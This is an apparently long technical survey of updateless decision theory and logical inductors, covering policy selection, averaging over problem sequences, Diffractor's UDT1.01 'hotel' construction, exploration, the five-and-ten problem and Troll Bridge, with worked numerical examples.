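Years later, Richard Ngo suggested in a comment that the agent repeat this step. It would first run the inductor to stage f(f(n)) and use those beliefs to decide how to use stage f(n), then use the beliefs at stage f(n) to decide how to use stage n. With the logarithmic f and n = 1,048,576, the agent would use stage 4 to decide how to use stage 20. In the invented history, the inductor has no beliefs about E even at stage 5.

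Demski replied that it would be better to look for a method that follows people's intuitions about which facts an agent should ignore in this way. An agent that is too updateless can hand control to beings that we don't think exist, because it bargains with inhabitants of worlds that a little more thought would have ruled out. An agent that is not updateless enough can miss chances to cooperate with distant agents that reason as it does.

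Martín Soto, who had tried such extra levels in his own work, agreed with Ngo that they can help in particular cases. But he argued that they do not remove the trade-off. Each new level gives more protection against acting on harmful knowledge, but also gives more power to a very early stage that makes sillier decisions. It is still necessary to choose how fast f should grow. Soto called the general problem "fundamentally unsolvable", because a market is too young when it has not learned enough, and the knowledge to be ignored comes from having learned too much. To avoid both, an agent must already know which information it wants. It can know this only if it has thought about the matter at length, in which case it has learned everything, or if it was lucky in its prior.

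The table of growth rates supports Soto's first point. If f is log₂ n, then f(f(n)) is log₂ log₂ n, so Ngo's scheme uses the slowest-growing of the three functions for the first decision. A fixed number of levels keeps the long-run guarantees but delays them further. If the number of levels grows with n so that the first decision always uses the same stage, the guarantees no longer apply to that decision.

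Soto's stronger claim is unproven, and he makes it only about the fully general case. He accepts that some f, or some way of delegating, may work well in our world, and that we could learn this by observation. Some special cases also have a principled answer. In the two-bit problem from *Doubts about Updatelessness*, the agent should first learn whatever the predictor holds fixed. This rule identifies the useful information without referring to a stage.

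### Later attempts

*Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* considers letting the agent decide when it has thought enough. At an early stage, the agent can always select the policy of waiting and choosing again later, so a fixed f need not determine its final choice. But the agent will commit too soon unless its early beliefs at least reflect how poor they are. Demski notes that logical induction gives "essentially no guarantees" about beliefs at short times, including beliefs about their own quality. The agent can also wait too long. An agent that waits from stage 300 to stage 3,000 still pays Omega, but one that waits until stage 6,000 refuses.

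Ideally, the early beliefs would already allow for anything later calculation might reveal, so that a policy chosen using them would respond well to it. Demski reported in 2019 that nobody had found such beliefs, and suggested that an agent could instead learn to be updateless, with no fixed prior to go back to. Its designers would specify what it should learn to get right, but Demski gives no algorithm for this.

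Later proposals loosen the hold of the prior. *Open-Minded Updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and SMK, 2023) lets an agent change some of its probabilities without fully updating on the evidence. Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025) gives an explicit rule of this kind, in which the agent divides its prior into hypotheses and has them bargain over the policy. If they reach no agreement, the agent falls back on the policy of an ordinary agent that updates. Otherwise it picks the policy π that maximises the product, over all hypotheses H, of

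E(U | π, H) − E(U | fallback, H),

which is what H gains by the agreement. Demski presents the rule as a way to handle uncertainty about values, but believes that it also covers uncertainty about which prior is correct.

*Geometric UDT* does not discuss inductors or their stages, but its rule can be applied to Omega's offer. The fallback is to refuse, which is worth 0. If "even" and "odd" are separate hypotheses, paying loses 10 dollars under the first and gains 100 under the second. The product is −1,000, whereas refusing gives 0, so the agent refuses. If a single hypothesis covers both parities equally, paying gains 45 dollars on average and the agent pays. The agent would also pay if there were a second Omega with the parities reversed, since paying both would gain 90 dollars under either hypothesis. For a single offer, the decision depends on how finely the agent divides its prior, which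 is again a choice about which facts to treat as open.

### Averaging over problems

The average decision theory of *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* compares strategies by their average results over the problems so far, instead of going back to an early stage. The agent keeps its current strategy until the average of another one on its finite list is higher by more than a margin ε, and then switches to the strategy with the highest average. It relies on a trusted account of logical counterfactuals to work out what the other strategies would have earned.

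The first 20 decimal digits of π illustrate the rule. Suppose the agent starts by refusing and ε is 1 dollar. The first digit is 1, which is odd, so an agent that pays would have received 100 dollars. The agent switches to paying, and in the second round it pays 10 dollars because the digit, 4, is even. Twelve of the 20 digits are odd and eight are even, so paying averages (12 × 100 − 8 × 10)/20 = 56 dollars per round, and the agent never switches back.

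The theorem about this agent assumes that the average utility of every strategy on the list approaches a limit and that the sequence is tail-dependent. Tail-dependence means that if two strategies act alike from some problem onwards and the average of one approaches a limit, the average of the other approaches the same limit. Actions in one problem may affect the next, as long as the effects of early mistakes on the average disappear over time. Under these conditions, the agent's average also approaches a limit, at most ε below that of the best strategy on the list.

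The proof begins with the fact that the averages converge, so from some point on each varies by less than ε/2, and the gap between any two varies by less than ε. After at most one more switch, no other strategy's average can exceed the current strategy's by more than ε, so the agent keeps that strategy forever. By tail-dependence, the agent's average approaches the same limit as the strategy's. This limit cannot be more than ε below another strategy's, or the agent would have switched again.

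Both conditions matter. If one early decision affects every later payoff, the agent ignores that effect when it chooses. If even and odd digits alternate in ever longer blocks, the averages may oscillate forever, and the agent may keep changing its choice with them.

A commenter on the post suggested that averaging introduces artificial logical uncertainty, and raised the idea of "un-updating", in which a well-informed reasoner works backwards to a less informed view. Demski did not think averaging was much like un-updating. To un-update, an agent picks a specific fact it wants to pretend not to know and returns the inductor to an earlier stage. An agent that averages can use the inductor's latest estimates, and only pretends not to know which problem in the sequence it faces.

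This gives averaging an advantage in the example with two facts. If the same Omega program runs throughout the sequence and only the digits change, the agent can know that the program pays the reward and still average over the digits. No single stage provided this combination of knowledge and ignorance. Averaging also avoids the crude beliefs of early stages. However, unlike policy selection, it needs a trusted account of what would have happened under other strategies.

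This approach also requires someone to choose the sequence. If a proportion s of the digits in the sequence are odd, paying earns an average of 110s − 10 dollars, so it is better than refusing only if s is above 1/11. This is the same threshold as before, but it applies to the frequency of odd digits instead of their early price. Someone who wants the agent to refuse can drop most of the odd digits from the sequence. Changing the order can also be enough. If π has infinitely many odd digits and infinitely many even ones, as seems almost certain, we can arrange the same problems so that 19 even digits come before each odd one, and paying then loses an average of 4.50 dollars.

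Demski compares the sequence to the prior of an updateless agent, since both determine which possibilities the agent prepares for. He suggests using the broader of two sequences unless there is a reason not to, but doubts that anyone will find a good universal sequence. An agent may be able to do well on several sequences at once if none contains another. That does not help with Omega, because the sequence of all digits contains the sequence of even digits.

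*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* lists as an advantage of policy selection that it gives similar results without placing the problem arbitrarily in a sequence. But the early stage learns what to expect from other problems, so policy selection still depends partly on this choice. Suppose Omega's published program always searches for an even digit. The sentence "the digit in problem n is odd" is then quick to write down and false for every n, so its price approaches 0 by provability induction. An agent that learns from these problems ends up refusing, even if it consults a stage too early for any trader to have computed the digits.

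## What an early stage believes about later questions

Choosing the right stage is of little use if the inductor has no meaningful beliefs at that stage about the problem the agent will face. Policy selection avoids this by choosing one policy for a range of problems, but then the early stage cannot judge each problem separately. Diffractor's *UDT1.01* (2024), a series of posts on making updateless decision theory workable for agents with limited computing power, looks for an inductor whose early stages can answer questions that no trader considered at the time.

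### More questions than prices

At stage n, the standard algorithm includes n traders, each with time to name only polynomially many sentences. If each names at most n² sentences, the algorithm prices at most a million sentences at stage 100. But an agent that will make 100 yes-or-no observations could end up in any of 2^100 situations, or about 10^30, and it may want to know what each action would be worth in each one. At stage 100, nearly all the sentences about those values have the default price of 0.

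Diffractor studies a simpler case, in which every sentence has the form "bit k of this sequence is 1". At stage n a standard inductor tends to have sensible prices for an opening stretch of bits whose length is polynomial in n. It also has sensible prices for some distant bits that follow an easily computed pattern, such as bits 1,000 and 10,000. Its prices for other distant bits may be useless.

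The remedy is to store the beliefs as a program instead of a list. The rule "give probability 1/2 to any claim that a distant digit of π is odd" takes one line and covers infinitely many sentences. Each stage would have a better program than the last. A later agent could run the program from stage 100 on a sentence that nobody had thought of at that stage.

The standard algorithm cannot price one sentence on its own, for two reasons. A trader's order for one sentence can depend on the price of any other, so the algorithm has to work out all the prices together. Each trader also has a single budget for all its bets, so the algorithm cannot check that a trader is within budget without knowing what that trader would order for every sentence that might come up.

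### Plannable and unplanned observations

Diffractor explains why an agent cannot avoid later questions by choosing a policy meant to cover every case. He divides observations, meaning any data that affect the agent's action, into two kinds. A plannable observation, such as Omega's request for 10 dollars, has an entry in the agent's policy. An unplanned observation affects the agent's choice but has no entry. The estimates that an agent uses to compare policies are typical examples of unplanned observations. If they had been different, the agent would have chosen another policy, yet it never decided in advance how to respond to them.

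The agent can make an unplanned observation plannable by adding entries to its policy. In policy selection, the policy takes the later prices P_n as input, so it can include the entry "pay if the price of R is above 0.9", where R is the statement that Omega's program pays the reward. But to rate this policy, the early stage has to estimate how often the price of R will exceed 0.9 and what will follow when it does, and those estimates are new unplanned observations.

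The policy also grows quickly with the number of observations. Twenty yes-or-no observations can form 2^20 sequences, or about a million. If the agent also reads one price after each observation, rounded to one of ten values, there are 20^20 sequences, or about 10^26. Diffractor concludes that an agent cannot plan for everything in advance and will have to learn when to act as if it had not learned something.

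### How long to think about a question

A program that answers questions needs time to run, but with enough time it will compute what the agent is supposed to ignore. If the early stage could run for much longer than k steps on the kth digit of π, it would compute the digit, and the agent would refuse to pay Omega.

Some extra time is unavoidable, because longer questions take longer to read. Diffractor proposes letting computing time grow only in proportion to the question's length. At one second per digit of the position, the early stage would have 13 seconds for the trillionth digit of π and 16 seconds for the quadrillionth. The quadrillionth digit is a thousand times further out, so the three extra seconds don't help compute it.

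The table shows how the proposal handles four versions of Omega's offer, all at the usual stakes.

| Fact that Omega uses | Length of the number in the question | Can the early stage work it out in time? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third digit of π, counting the initial 3 | 1 digit | Yes, it is 4 | Refuse |
| Trillionth digit of π | 13 digits | No | Pay |
| Whether 206,892,346 is even | 9 digits | Yes, from the last digit | Refuse |
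| Billionth digit of π, with the position written as 1 + 1 + 1 + … | A billion ones | Yes, in about the time it takes to read the question | Refuse |

The first two rows match a common intuition, but they don't show at which position the agent switches from refusing to paying. On this proposal, that depends on the agent's speed. Suppose the early stage can compute a million digits of π per second and may think for seven seconds per digit in the position number. For eight-digit position numbers it has 56 seconds, enough to reach the 56 millionth digit of π. For nine-digit position numbers it has 63 seconds, enough to reach the 63 millionth digit, but these positions start at 100 million. The agent therefore refuses up to position 56 million and pays beyond it.

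The last row shows that the agent's decision depends on the wording of the question as well as the fact. An agent that pays when Omega writes "1,000,000,000" refuses when Omega writes out a billion ones. Diffractor considers this useful because a rule that allows only linear time can imitate one that allows more time when the question is padded. It also lets Omega influence the decision by choosing the notation, and an Omega that wants the 10 dollars will choose a short one.

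The same limit on thinking may help a powerful agent cooperate with a weak one. Suppose the weak agent cooperates only if it can see that the powerful one will decide by quick, simple reasoning. If the powerful agent fully simulates its partner, sees it defect and defects in return, it loses the chance to cooperate. If it instead leaves the decision to an early stage that thinks only briefly, the weak agent may be able to follow the reasoning. Diffractor expects the proposal to handle such cases well but gives no proof.

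### A hotel for sentences

Applied to an inductor, the proposal limits the time each trader can spend on each sentence to a polynomial in the stage number plus an amount proportional to the sentence's length. The agent must still choose a stage, because at a late stage the polynomial part alone allows enough time to compute the digit. The limit also doesn't remove the two obstacles in the standard algorithm. With infinitely many sentences available, the algorithm would have to balance infinitely many prices at once, which no program can do, and check infinitely many bets against each budget.

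Diffractor deals with both problems by sorting the sentences, using a picture based on Hilbert's Hotel, an imaginary hotel with infinitely many rooms. Every sentence has a room on the floor that matches its length, so sentences of 12 symbols are on floor 12, and each floor has finitely many rooms. At each stage, trading goes as follows:

1. A trader takes money from a bank on the ground floor and carries it up the hotel.
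2. On each floor it places orders for the sentences there. These orders may depend on the prices of sentences of the same length or shorter, at the current stage or earlier ones. They may not depend on any price from a higher floor.
3. The algorithm finds prices for the floor at which the orders balance, by the same fixed-point method as in the standard inductor.
4. The trader leaves some of its remaining money on the floor, where it can use it at the next stage, and takes the rest up to the next floor.
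5. When the deductive process proves a sentence, the bank checks how many shares of it the trader holds and pays the trader on the ground floor at the next stage.

To price a sentence of 12 symbols at stage 20, the algorithm needs only floors 1 to 12 at stages 1 to 20. That is at most 12 × 20 = 240 fixed-point problems, each with finitely many prices. An agent at stage 1,000,000 can therefore calculate the stage-20 price of a sentence, even if no one calculated it at the time. The later agent supplies the computing power, but the traders have only the time and theorems they had at stage 20.

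The budgets are local too. If a trader brings 3 dollars up to floor 12 and has 2 dollars there from the previous stage, it can lose at most 5 dollars on that floor. The algorithm can set this limit without using any information about what the trader will do higher up. To bring money back down, a trader can spend 5 dollars on five shares of a long but obvious truth, which pay back the 5 dollars on the ground floor when the proof arrives.

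These calculations are finite but slow. If sentences are strings of two symbols, stage 40 may have up to 2^40 of them, or about a trillion, and the algorithm has to price them all together. The time limit applies to each trader's computation about a sentence, while the search for prices takes far longer.

### Other ways of sorting

Length is only one way to sort sentences. The general version, which Diffractor calls a dependency structure, puts every pair of a sentence and a stage into a group and partly orders the groups. Orders in one group may depend on prices in the same group and in the groups below it. The structure has to meet five conditions:

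1. Each group has only finitely many groups below it, so the algorithm can price it after solving finitely many other problems.
2. Each group has another group above it, so money always has somewhere to go.
3. Each group contains at least one sentence and at most finitely many.
4. No price depends on prices from a later stage.
5. Each stage has a lowest group, where the bank can pay out money.

In the hotel, a group consists of all sentences of one length at one stage. For example, money left over from length 12 at stage 20 can move to length 13 at stage 20 or to length 12 at stage 21. In general, a trader needs two programs, one to place orders and one to divide leftover money among the groups immediately above. Such groups always exist. Any group x has some group z above it, and by the first condition only finitely many groups lie above x and no higher than z. The lowest of these are immediately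 above x.

### What the sorting costs

The one-way flow of information prevents traders from correcting some bad prices. Consider a share that pays an amount equal to the agent's utility, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the share costs 0.40 now, while the inductor expects it to cost 0.60 at a later stage. In a standard inductor, a trader could buy the share for 0.40 and use bets on the later price to lock in a gain of 0.20. This Dutch book pushes the current price and the expected later price together. In the hotel, a sentence about the later price is longer than a sentence about the utility itself, so a trader deciding whether to buy the share is not allowed to look at the longer sentence.

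A designer can merge the lowest levels so that all sentences up to some length can depend on each other, but that length has to be finite. For longer sentences, the inductor may estimate that the agent's prospects are poor in general, while its estimates for particular cases imply that they are good. The better estimates for particular cases never correct the general one. Diffractor had used a Dutch book of this type to argue that an agent would want to adopt a particular decision procedure, and has not found a replacement for that step.

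A trader can also lose money by carrying it upwards forever. Suppose one trader leaves 1/2 of its money on the first floor, 1/3 of the rest on the second, 1/4 of what then remains on the third, and so on. After N floors it still carries 1/(N + 1) of its money, so in the limit it leaves all of it on the floors. A second trader leaves 1/4 of its money on the first floor, then 1/9 and 1/16 of what remains on the next two, and so on. It always carries more than half of its original money upwards, and that half is lost for good. No program can reliably distinguish the two kinds of strategy, so the bank treats money that has gone beyond the floors it can check as lost.

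Careful traders have little power on high floors. If the first trader starts with 100 dollars, it has one cent left after 9,999 floors. A more patient trader that has carried a dollar to the same floor can set any prices it likes there, even foolish ones. Every strategy that never loses money to infinity has this weakness, because the amount it carries always shrinks towards zero.

A trader can correct the prices of very distant sentences if it is willing to wait for its money. At stage m, it could work through the sentences in order up to the 2^m-th, correcting prices as it goes, then spend its remaining money on an obviously true sentence there and get the money back around stage 2^m. If it started at stage 2, it would trade again at stages 4, 16 and 65,536, and then not until stage 2^65,536. The prices of distant sentences would be good at those few stages and unreliable at most others.

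Diffractor recalls a more useful result and is fairly sure of it. For any constant c, sentences of up to cn symbols are eventually well priced at stage n, and the same may hold for any polynomial in n. The posts don't prove it. If this is right, the hotel covers the exponentially many situations that caused the trouble, because a history of n yes-or-no observations can be written in about n symbols. Much longer sentences would still have worthless prices at most stages.

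### How much a distant choice matters

Bad beliefs about distant situations do little harm if the agent doesn't rely on them in those situations. To measure how much the agent should rely on them, Diffractor uses influence measures, which describe how strongly the agent's choice in one situation affects what happens in another. With two actions and two possible observations, the influence of situation s on situation t is the change in the probability of the next observation in t when the agent switches its action in s.

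In Omega's offer, let s be the situation where the digit is even and Omega asks for 10 dollars, and t the situation where the digit is odd. If Omega predicts perfectly, switching from refusing to paying in s raises the probability of the reward in t from 0 to 1, so the influence is 1. If Omega kept its word only one time in 20, the influence would be 0.05, and an agent that gives each parity probability 1/2 should refuse to pay.

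These numbers make sense only if the effect of a choice in s does not depend on the agent's policy elsewhere. Diffractor calls environments with this property locally affine. In other environments, the agent can start from a default policy and measure the effect of small changes to it. With 20 yes-or-no observations, listing the influence of every situation on every other takes about 2^40 numbers, or a trillion. An early stage that tracks only how each later choice affects its own expected utility needs about a million. A very early stage still could not list that many, but the hotel could supply any one of them on request.

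Even in a locally affine environment, the effect on utility can depend on the agent's expectations about itself. Suppose the agent can take a safe 0.5 or fight a monster, which pays 1 if the monster is unprepared and 0 otherwise, and the monster is prepared with the same probability p that the agent fights. The expected utility is

p(1 − p) + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5 + 0.5p − p²,

which is highest at p = 1/4. If the agent expects to fight 10% of the time, fighting slightly more often helps. If it expects to fight 40% of the time, fighting slightly more often hurts.

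Influence measures also show when an early stage could bind the agent forever. An environment might reward one exact plan and punish any departure from it, however late, by making something bad happen at the beginning. An agent that believes it is in this environment can never learn that this belief is wrong, because it can always suppose that the punishment happens in a branch it doesn't see. Every later choice then seems to have great influence on the beginning.

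If a locally affine environment gives genuine probabilities, between 0 and 1, for every policy, only a limited number of situations can strongly influence an early event. Suppose one policy always chooses the action that makes the event more likely, and another always chooses the action that makes it less likely. The difference between the event's probabilities under the two policies is the sum of all the situations' influences on it. This difference cannot exceed 1, so at most ten situations can each have an influence of 0.1 or more.

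As a rough test, Diffractor compares how much the agent's situation influences the start with the probability of reaching that situation. If the influence is larger, effects on the past will tend to control the decision. The total influence is at most 1, so the probabilities of all situations where the influence is larger also add up to at most 1, and the agent will be in one of them at most once on average. However, in a history that the early stage considered very improbable, the agent could be in such situations many times.

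To prevent this, influence should fall faster than probability as the history gets longer. Suppose the two start out equal, and each new observation halves the probability of the history but cuts its influence to a third. After ten observations, the influence is (2/3)^10, or about 1.7%, of the probability. By then the early stage may have worthless beliefs about the agent's situation, but it expects the agent's choice to have almost no effect on it, so the agent can consult a later stage instead. If each observation halved both quantities, their ratio would not change, and the agent would have to keep consulting the early stage. Diffractor proposes this faster decay as a condition to aim for, but has not shown that an inductor's beliefs satisfy it.

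The obstacle is that a trader can claim a large influence while risking very little money. Suppose only one trader deals in a sentence and orders t × (0.9 − p) shares at price p. The order is zero at p = 0.9, so the algorithm sets the price there, whether t is a thousand or a billionth. A trader with almost no money could make thousands of distant choices look important at the early stage and lose next to nothing when it turned out to be wrong.

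An auction might stop this by making traders pay in proportion to the influence they claim. If a trader has one dollar and must put down 5 cents to claim an influence of 0.05, it can make only 20 such claims at one stage, because any refund comes at the next stage. Diffractor thinks such an auction could work but has not found a way to build one into the inductor.

UDT1.01 is a procedure for acting on observations the agent did not plan for. Diffractor reports a proof that adding a little UDT1.01 to any mixture of procedures an agent already uses is at least as good as adding a little of any other procedure. Diffractor calls the proof's assumptions worryingly strong. The procedure does not yet work with a logical inductor as its source of beliefs. The series was planned to have ten posts, with the algorithm in the eighth, but as of December 2025 its page listed only the first five.

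## Actions the agent does not take

An agent that goes back to an early stage can condition on each of its possible actions, because it does not yet know which one it will take. But the resulting conditional probabilities can be well defined and still be wrong. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) points out that an agent that is part of its own environment has no known function from actions to outcomes. It has to learn what each action leads to, and if it never takes an action, it may never find out that its beliefs about that action are false.

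### Five and ten

Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between 5 and 10 dollars. In problem n it takes A_n dollars and gets utility U_n = A_n/10, which is 0.5 or 1. The agent runs its inductor to stage n and takes the 5 if the expected utility conditional on taking 5 is higher than the expected utility conditional on taking 10. Otherwise it takes the 10. It should take the 10, but Garrabrant described a logical inductor that would apparently lead it to take the 5 every time.

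In Garrabrant's construction, one trader starts with most of the money and places conditional bets, which are void if their condition turns out false. A trader can build such a bet from ordinary shares. To bet at a price of 0.9 that the utility is 0 if the agent takes the 10, it buys one share of "the agent takes the 10 and gets 0" and 0.9 shares of "the agent does not take the 10". If the agent takes the 5, the second purchase pays back the 0.9. If the agent takes the 10, the first purchase pays 1 if the utility is 0 and nothing otherwise.

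The rich trader uses these bets to hold the expected utility of taking the 5 near 0.5 and that of taking the 10 near 0, so the agent takes the 5. The trader's bets about the 5 are accurate and its bets about the 10 are void, so it loses nothing and can do the same in the next problem. Other traders may bet that the 10 would yield 1, but their bets are void too, so they never earn the money they would need to move the price.

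This mistake does not come from dividing by zero. At an early stage, the price of "the agent takes the 10" might be 0.30, and the price of "the agent takes the 10 and gets 1" might be 0.003. The probability of getting 1, conditional on taking the 10, is then well defined and equal to 1%.

A commenter replied that the problem disappears if the inductor's prices at each stage satisfy the rules for "and", "or" and "not", and every sentence already proved has a price of 1. "If the agent takes the 10, its utility is 1" follows directly from the definition of U_n. Once that sentence has a price of 1, "the agent takes the 10 and gets 0" must have a price of 0, and no amount of money can hold the expected utility down.

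The commenter also explained why this is not a general solution. The five-and-ten problem is only an illustration, and the approach is meant for problems in which the agent lacks the computing power to prove what each action yields. The agent must then generalise from experience, but it has none of actions it never takes. Someone else suggested funding traders to bet that every action has at least some small probability. This would not help unless the agent sometimes takes the action, because otherwise the rich trader's bet is void and it loses no money, however likely the action seemed beforehand.

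The construction has a gap even for the standard inductor, which Diffractor found in *Passing Troll Bridge* (2018). The algorithm limits a trader's trades by what the trader could lose in the worlds that D_n leaves open. Once D_n contains "if the agent takes the 10, its utility is 1", buying that sentence cannot lose money in any of them, so the budget no longer limits the purchase. A small trader can wait for the proof and then buy as many shares as it has time to name, a number that can grow doubly exponentially with the stage. Its purchase then outweighs the rich trader's. Diffractor strongly suspects that the order in which theorems arrive determines whether the inductor settles on the 5 or the 10, and that a suitable order could make any given inductor settle on either.

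### Taking an action to learn about it

The usual remedy is exploration. In Garrabrant's version, the agent takes any action to which P_n gives a probability below some small ε, and compares expected utilities only if there is no such action. With ε = 0.01, the agent takes the 10 whenever P_n gives that action a probability below 0.01. The probability of "the agent takes the 10" cannot stay below 0.01, because traders would buy the sentence and be right every time. It stays close to 0.01, and the agent takes the 10 in about 1% of problems, but traders cannot predict which ones.

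Each time this happens, the bets about the 10 are settled. The rich trader has bet that the 10 yields nothing, so it loses money, and after enough losses it can no longer hold the price down. From then on, the agent takes the 10 in all but about 1% of problems.

The rate of exploration can fall over time, but not too fast. *Density Zero Exploration* (2017), which credits the idea to Garrabrant, explains that the total amount of exploration must be infinite for traders that bet against good actions to lose arbitrarily large sums. An agent that explores with probability 2^(−n) in problem n expects to explore only once in total, and a rich enough trader can absorb the losses. With probability 1/n, the total 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, although the agent expects to explore only about 14 times in the first million problems.

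Rare actions also leave the agent with poor estimates. An error of 0.001 in the price of "the agent takes this action and gets 1" becomes an error of 0.002 in the conditional probability if the action has probability 0.5, and an error of 0.1 if it has probability 0.01.

A more serious objection is that some actions are irreversible disasters, and an agent that explores forever will eventually take one. In *Musings on Exploration* (2018), Diffractor predicts that an agent able to rewrite itself would remove its exploration step for this reason. Diffractor would prefer an agent that experiments only when it expects the knowledge to be worth the risk. One commenter answered that an inductor learns mostly from the exploration of similar but simpler agents, which it can simulate, so few agents need to suffer such a disaster. Diffractor replied that this would not make any agent explore less. Demski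 was not convinced that the agent would remove the step, since it might recognise that it needs exploration to reason about its alternatives.

### When a predictor cannot foresee the exploration

Garrabrant shows how unforeseen exploration can mislead an agent, using a variant of Newcomb's problem with the utility

U_n = (A_n + 100 × P_n(A_n = 5)) / 1000.

The agent gains a little by taking the 10 and much more by being expected to take the 5. The predictor has the same beliefs as the agent, P_n, so it cannot predict when the agent will explore. The table leaves out the division by 1000 and assumes the agent explores 1% of the time.

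| What the agent usually takes | Predicted probability of 5 | Payoff if it takes 5 | Payoff if it takes 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.99 | 104 | 109 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 6 | 11 |

The agent's experiments show that taking the 10 is worth 5 more than taking the 5, whatever the agent usually does. It therefore settles on the 10 and gets 11, when it could have had 104 by usually taking the 5. Its measurements are accurate, but each one compares two actions under the same prediction, so they don't capture the effect of the prediction, which determines most of the payoff.

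The same thing happens in a Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent of similar power that tries to imitate the agent. If both start by cooperating, the agent's random defections are unrelated to what the opponent predicts, so the agent does better each time it defects. The agent learns to defect, and its opponent learns to expect this. A commenter on *Predictable Exploration* wrote that an agent creates a logical link between its action and X when it computes X and responds to the result, and cuts the link when it acts to make a predicted result improbable.

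Bell, Linsefors and colleagues prove a related result about reinforcement learners that estimate the value of each action. Such a learner can converge only to a ratifiable policy, meaning that every action the policy uses is optimal given that the agent follows it. "Usually take the 5" is not ratifiable in Garrabrant's example, because an agent that follows it would get 109 instead of 104 by taking the 10.

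Policy selection makes exploration more predictable. The agent decides at stage f(n) whether to explore and which policy to try, and by stage n the inductor has had time to repeat that calculation. If the agent tries the policy "take the 5" in Garrabrant's example, P_n gives the 5 a probability near 1, and the agent gets about 105. If it tries "take the 10", it gets about 10, so the experiments now favour the 5.

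But if the predictor itself stops at stage f(n), it cannot foresee the exploration, and the agent learns to take the 10 again.

### Actions and outcomes with a common cause

Even accurate conditional probabilities measure only correlation. In the smoking lesion problem, a standard example in decision theory, a lesion causes both cancer and a liking for smoking, while smoking itself is harmless. Suppose that 20 of 100 people have the lesion, and that 90% of them smoke, compared with 10% of everyone else. Then 18 of the 26 smokers have the lesion, or about 69%, but only 2 of the 74 non-smokers do, or about 3%. Someone who conditions on smoking expects cancer and so abstains, although abstaining has no effect on the lesion.

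Exploration that is unconnected to anything else helps here. People who smoke because of a random draw are no more likely than others to have the lesion, so their results show that smoking is harmless. Self-knowledge can also help. If the lesion leads to smoking only through a craving, someone who already knows whether they have the craving learns nothing more about the lesion from their choice.

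An early stage may lack this self-knowledge. Going back to such a stage restores the correlation between the agent's policy and a predictor's guess, which the agent needs in Newcomb's problem. But it can also restore a correlation that the agent should ignore. Conditional probabilities do not distinguish between the two kinds of correlation.

### Troll Bridge

*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* concedes that its method fails on Troll Bridge, a problem due mainly to Sam Eisenstat. An agent can stay on its side of a river and get 5, or cross a bridge and get 10 if it crosses safely. If the agent crosses because of its exploration step, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0. An agent that crossed every time because it thought crossing was best would always get 10.

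A learner could fail here through bad luck in its initial beliefs. If it starts out believing crossing is dangerous, it crosses only when exploring, and the troll confirms its belief every time. The main difficulty is that even an agent with favourable beliefs about the bridge seems bound to stop crossing, because it finds a proof that crossing is bad.

The proof uses Löb's theorem, which states that a theory such as Peano arithmetic proves "if S is provable, then S is true" only when it also proves S. This is surprising because one might expect the theory to prove that statement for every sentence S, including false ones it will never prove.

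Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose a theory T proves "if S is provable in T, then S". Adding "not S" to T as an axiom gives an enlarged theory that proves S is not provable in T. T fails to prove S exactly when the enlarged theory is consistent, so the enlarged theory has proved its own consistency. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* explains that a consistent theory of this kind cannot do that. The enlarged theory is therefore inconsistent, so T proves S.

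For Troll Bridge, let C be the sentence "if the agent crosses in problem n, it gets 0". The argument in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* runs as follows:

1. Suppose that the inductor has a proof of C by stage f(n).
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses.
3. Either the agent is exploring, or the policy it rated highest told it to cross.
4. If n is large enough, the highest-rated policy did not tell it to cross. The inductor had a proof of C, so it expected about 0 from crossing and 5 from staying.
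5. The agent must therefore be exploring, so the troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0.
6. Steps 2 to 5 show that if the agent crosses, it gets 0. This is C.
7. Steps 1 to 6 show that if C has a proof by stage f(n), then C is true.
8. The agent's axioms are strong enough to prove step 7. By Löb's theorem, they also prove C.
9. Once the inductor finds this proof, it rates crossing at about 0, and the agent stays on its own side except when exploring.

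The argument does not show that the bridge is dangerous to an agent that crosses for a good reason. C is true only because the agent acts on the proof and never crosses except to explore. An agent could cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each time, and then find the proof and stop crossing.

The agent refuses to cross because it is certain that the bridge would explode, not because it is weighing a small risk against a large gain. In a version for agents that assign probability 0 to anything they can refute, staying is worth 0, crossing safely is worth 10 and being blown up is worth −10. Demski points out that the agent would still refuse to cross if being blown up were worth only −0.000001.

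Choosing the policy at an earlier stage does not help for long. Suppose the inductor finds the general argument at stage 5,000. If f(n) is the square root of n, the agent stops crossing around problem 25,000,000. If f(n) is the base-2 logarithm of n, it stops around problem 2^5000. One argument covers every sufficiently large n, so Troll Bridge, unlike a series of ever harder logical coins, does not get harder as n grows. Demski concludes that any f that keeps growing eventually reaches the stage where the inductor finds the argument.

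### Does the proof work for inductors?

Demski had not checked the argument in detail. Paul Christiano did not believe it and warned that both "sufficiently large" and the use of Löb's theorem needed great care. He suggested testing the argument on a case where a trader with 90% of the initial money trades to make the agent cross. If that trader could keep the price of a successful crossing high despite a proof of C, step 4 would fail.

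Demski answered that whether step 4 holds depends on how the inductor treats proofs. If a sentence's price jumps to 1 as soon as it is proved, a proof of C eliminates the rich trader at once, and step 4 holds. In the standard inductor, the price of a proved sentence approaches 1 quickly but not immediately. Demski would have been surprised if this made much difference, but could see how it might block the proof.

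A later commenter on Troll Bridge raised a different difficulty with using Löb's theorem. If "provable" means that the agent's own limited search can find a proof, only finitely many proofs count, but the ordinary theorem is about provability without such a limit. In 2016 Critch published a version for proofs of bounded length, but Demski does not check in his sketch whether it applies here.

Diffractor's *Passing Troll Bridge* analyzes Christiano's test case, with payoffs of 1 for crossing safely, 0.5 for staying and 0 for being blown up. The inductor whose prices jump probably fails. The standard inductor can apparently fail too, because of the same gap that undermines Garrabrant's five-and-ten construction. Once C has a proof, any small trader can safely order an enormous number of shares against crossing, and the rich trader cannot match the order.

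Diffractor then changed the algorithm to limit how many shares a trader can move at once, even when it is betting on a proved sentence. In this version, a rich "enforcer" starts buying shares in successful crossing when their price falls below 51 cents, and has spent all its money by the time the price falls to 50.5 cents. As long as the enforcer has enough money, crossing looks better than staying, so the agent crosses. Nearly all its crossings succeed because it rarely explores, so the enforcer's shares usually pay a dollar, and the traders that sold them at about 51 cents lose money on average. A proof of C would not stop the agent from crossing, so the argument fails at step 4 and no such proof appears.

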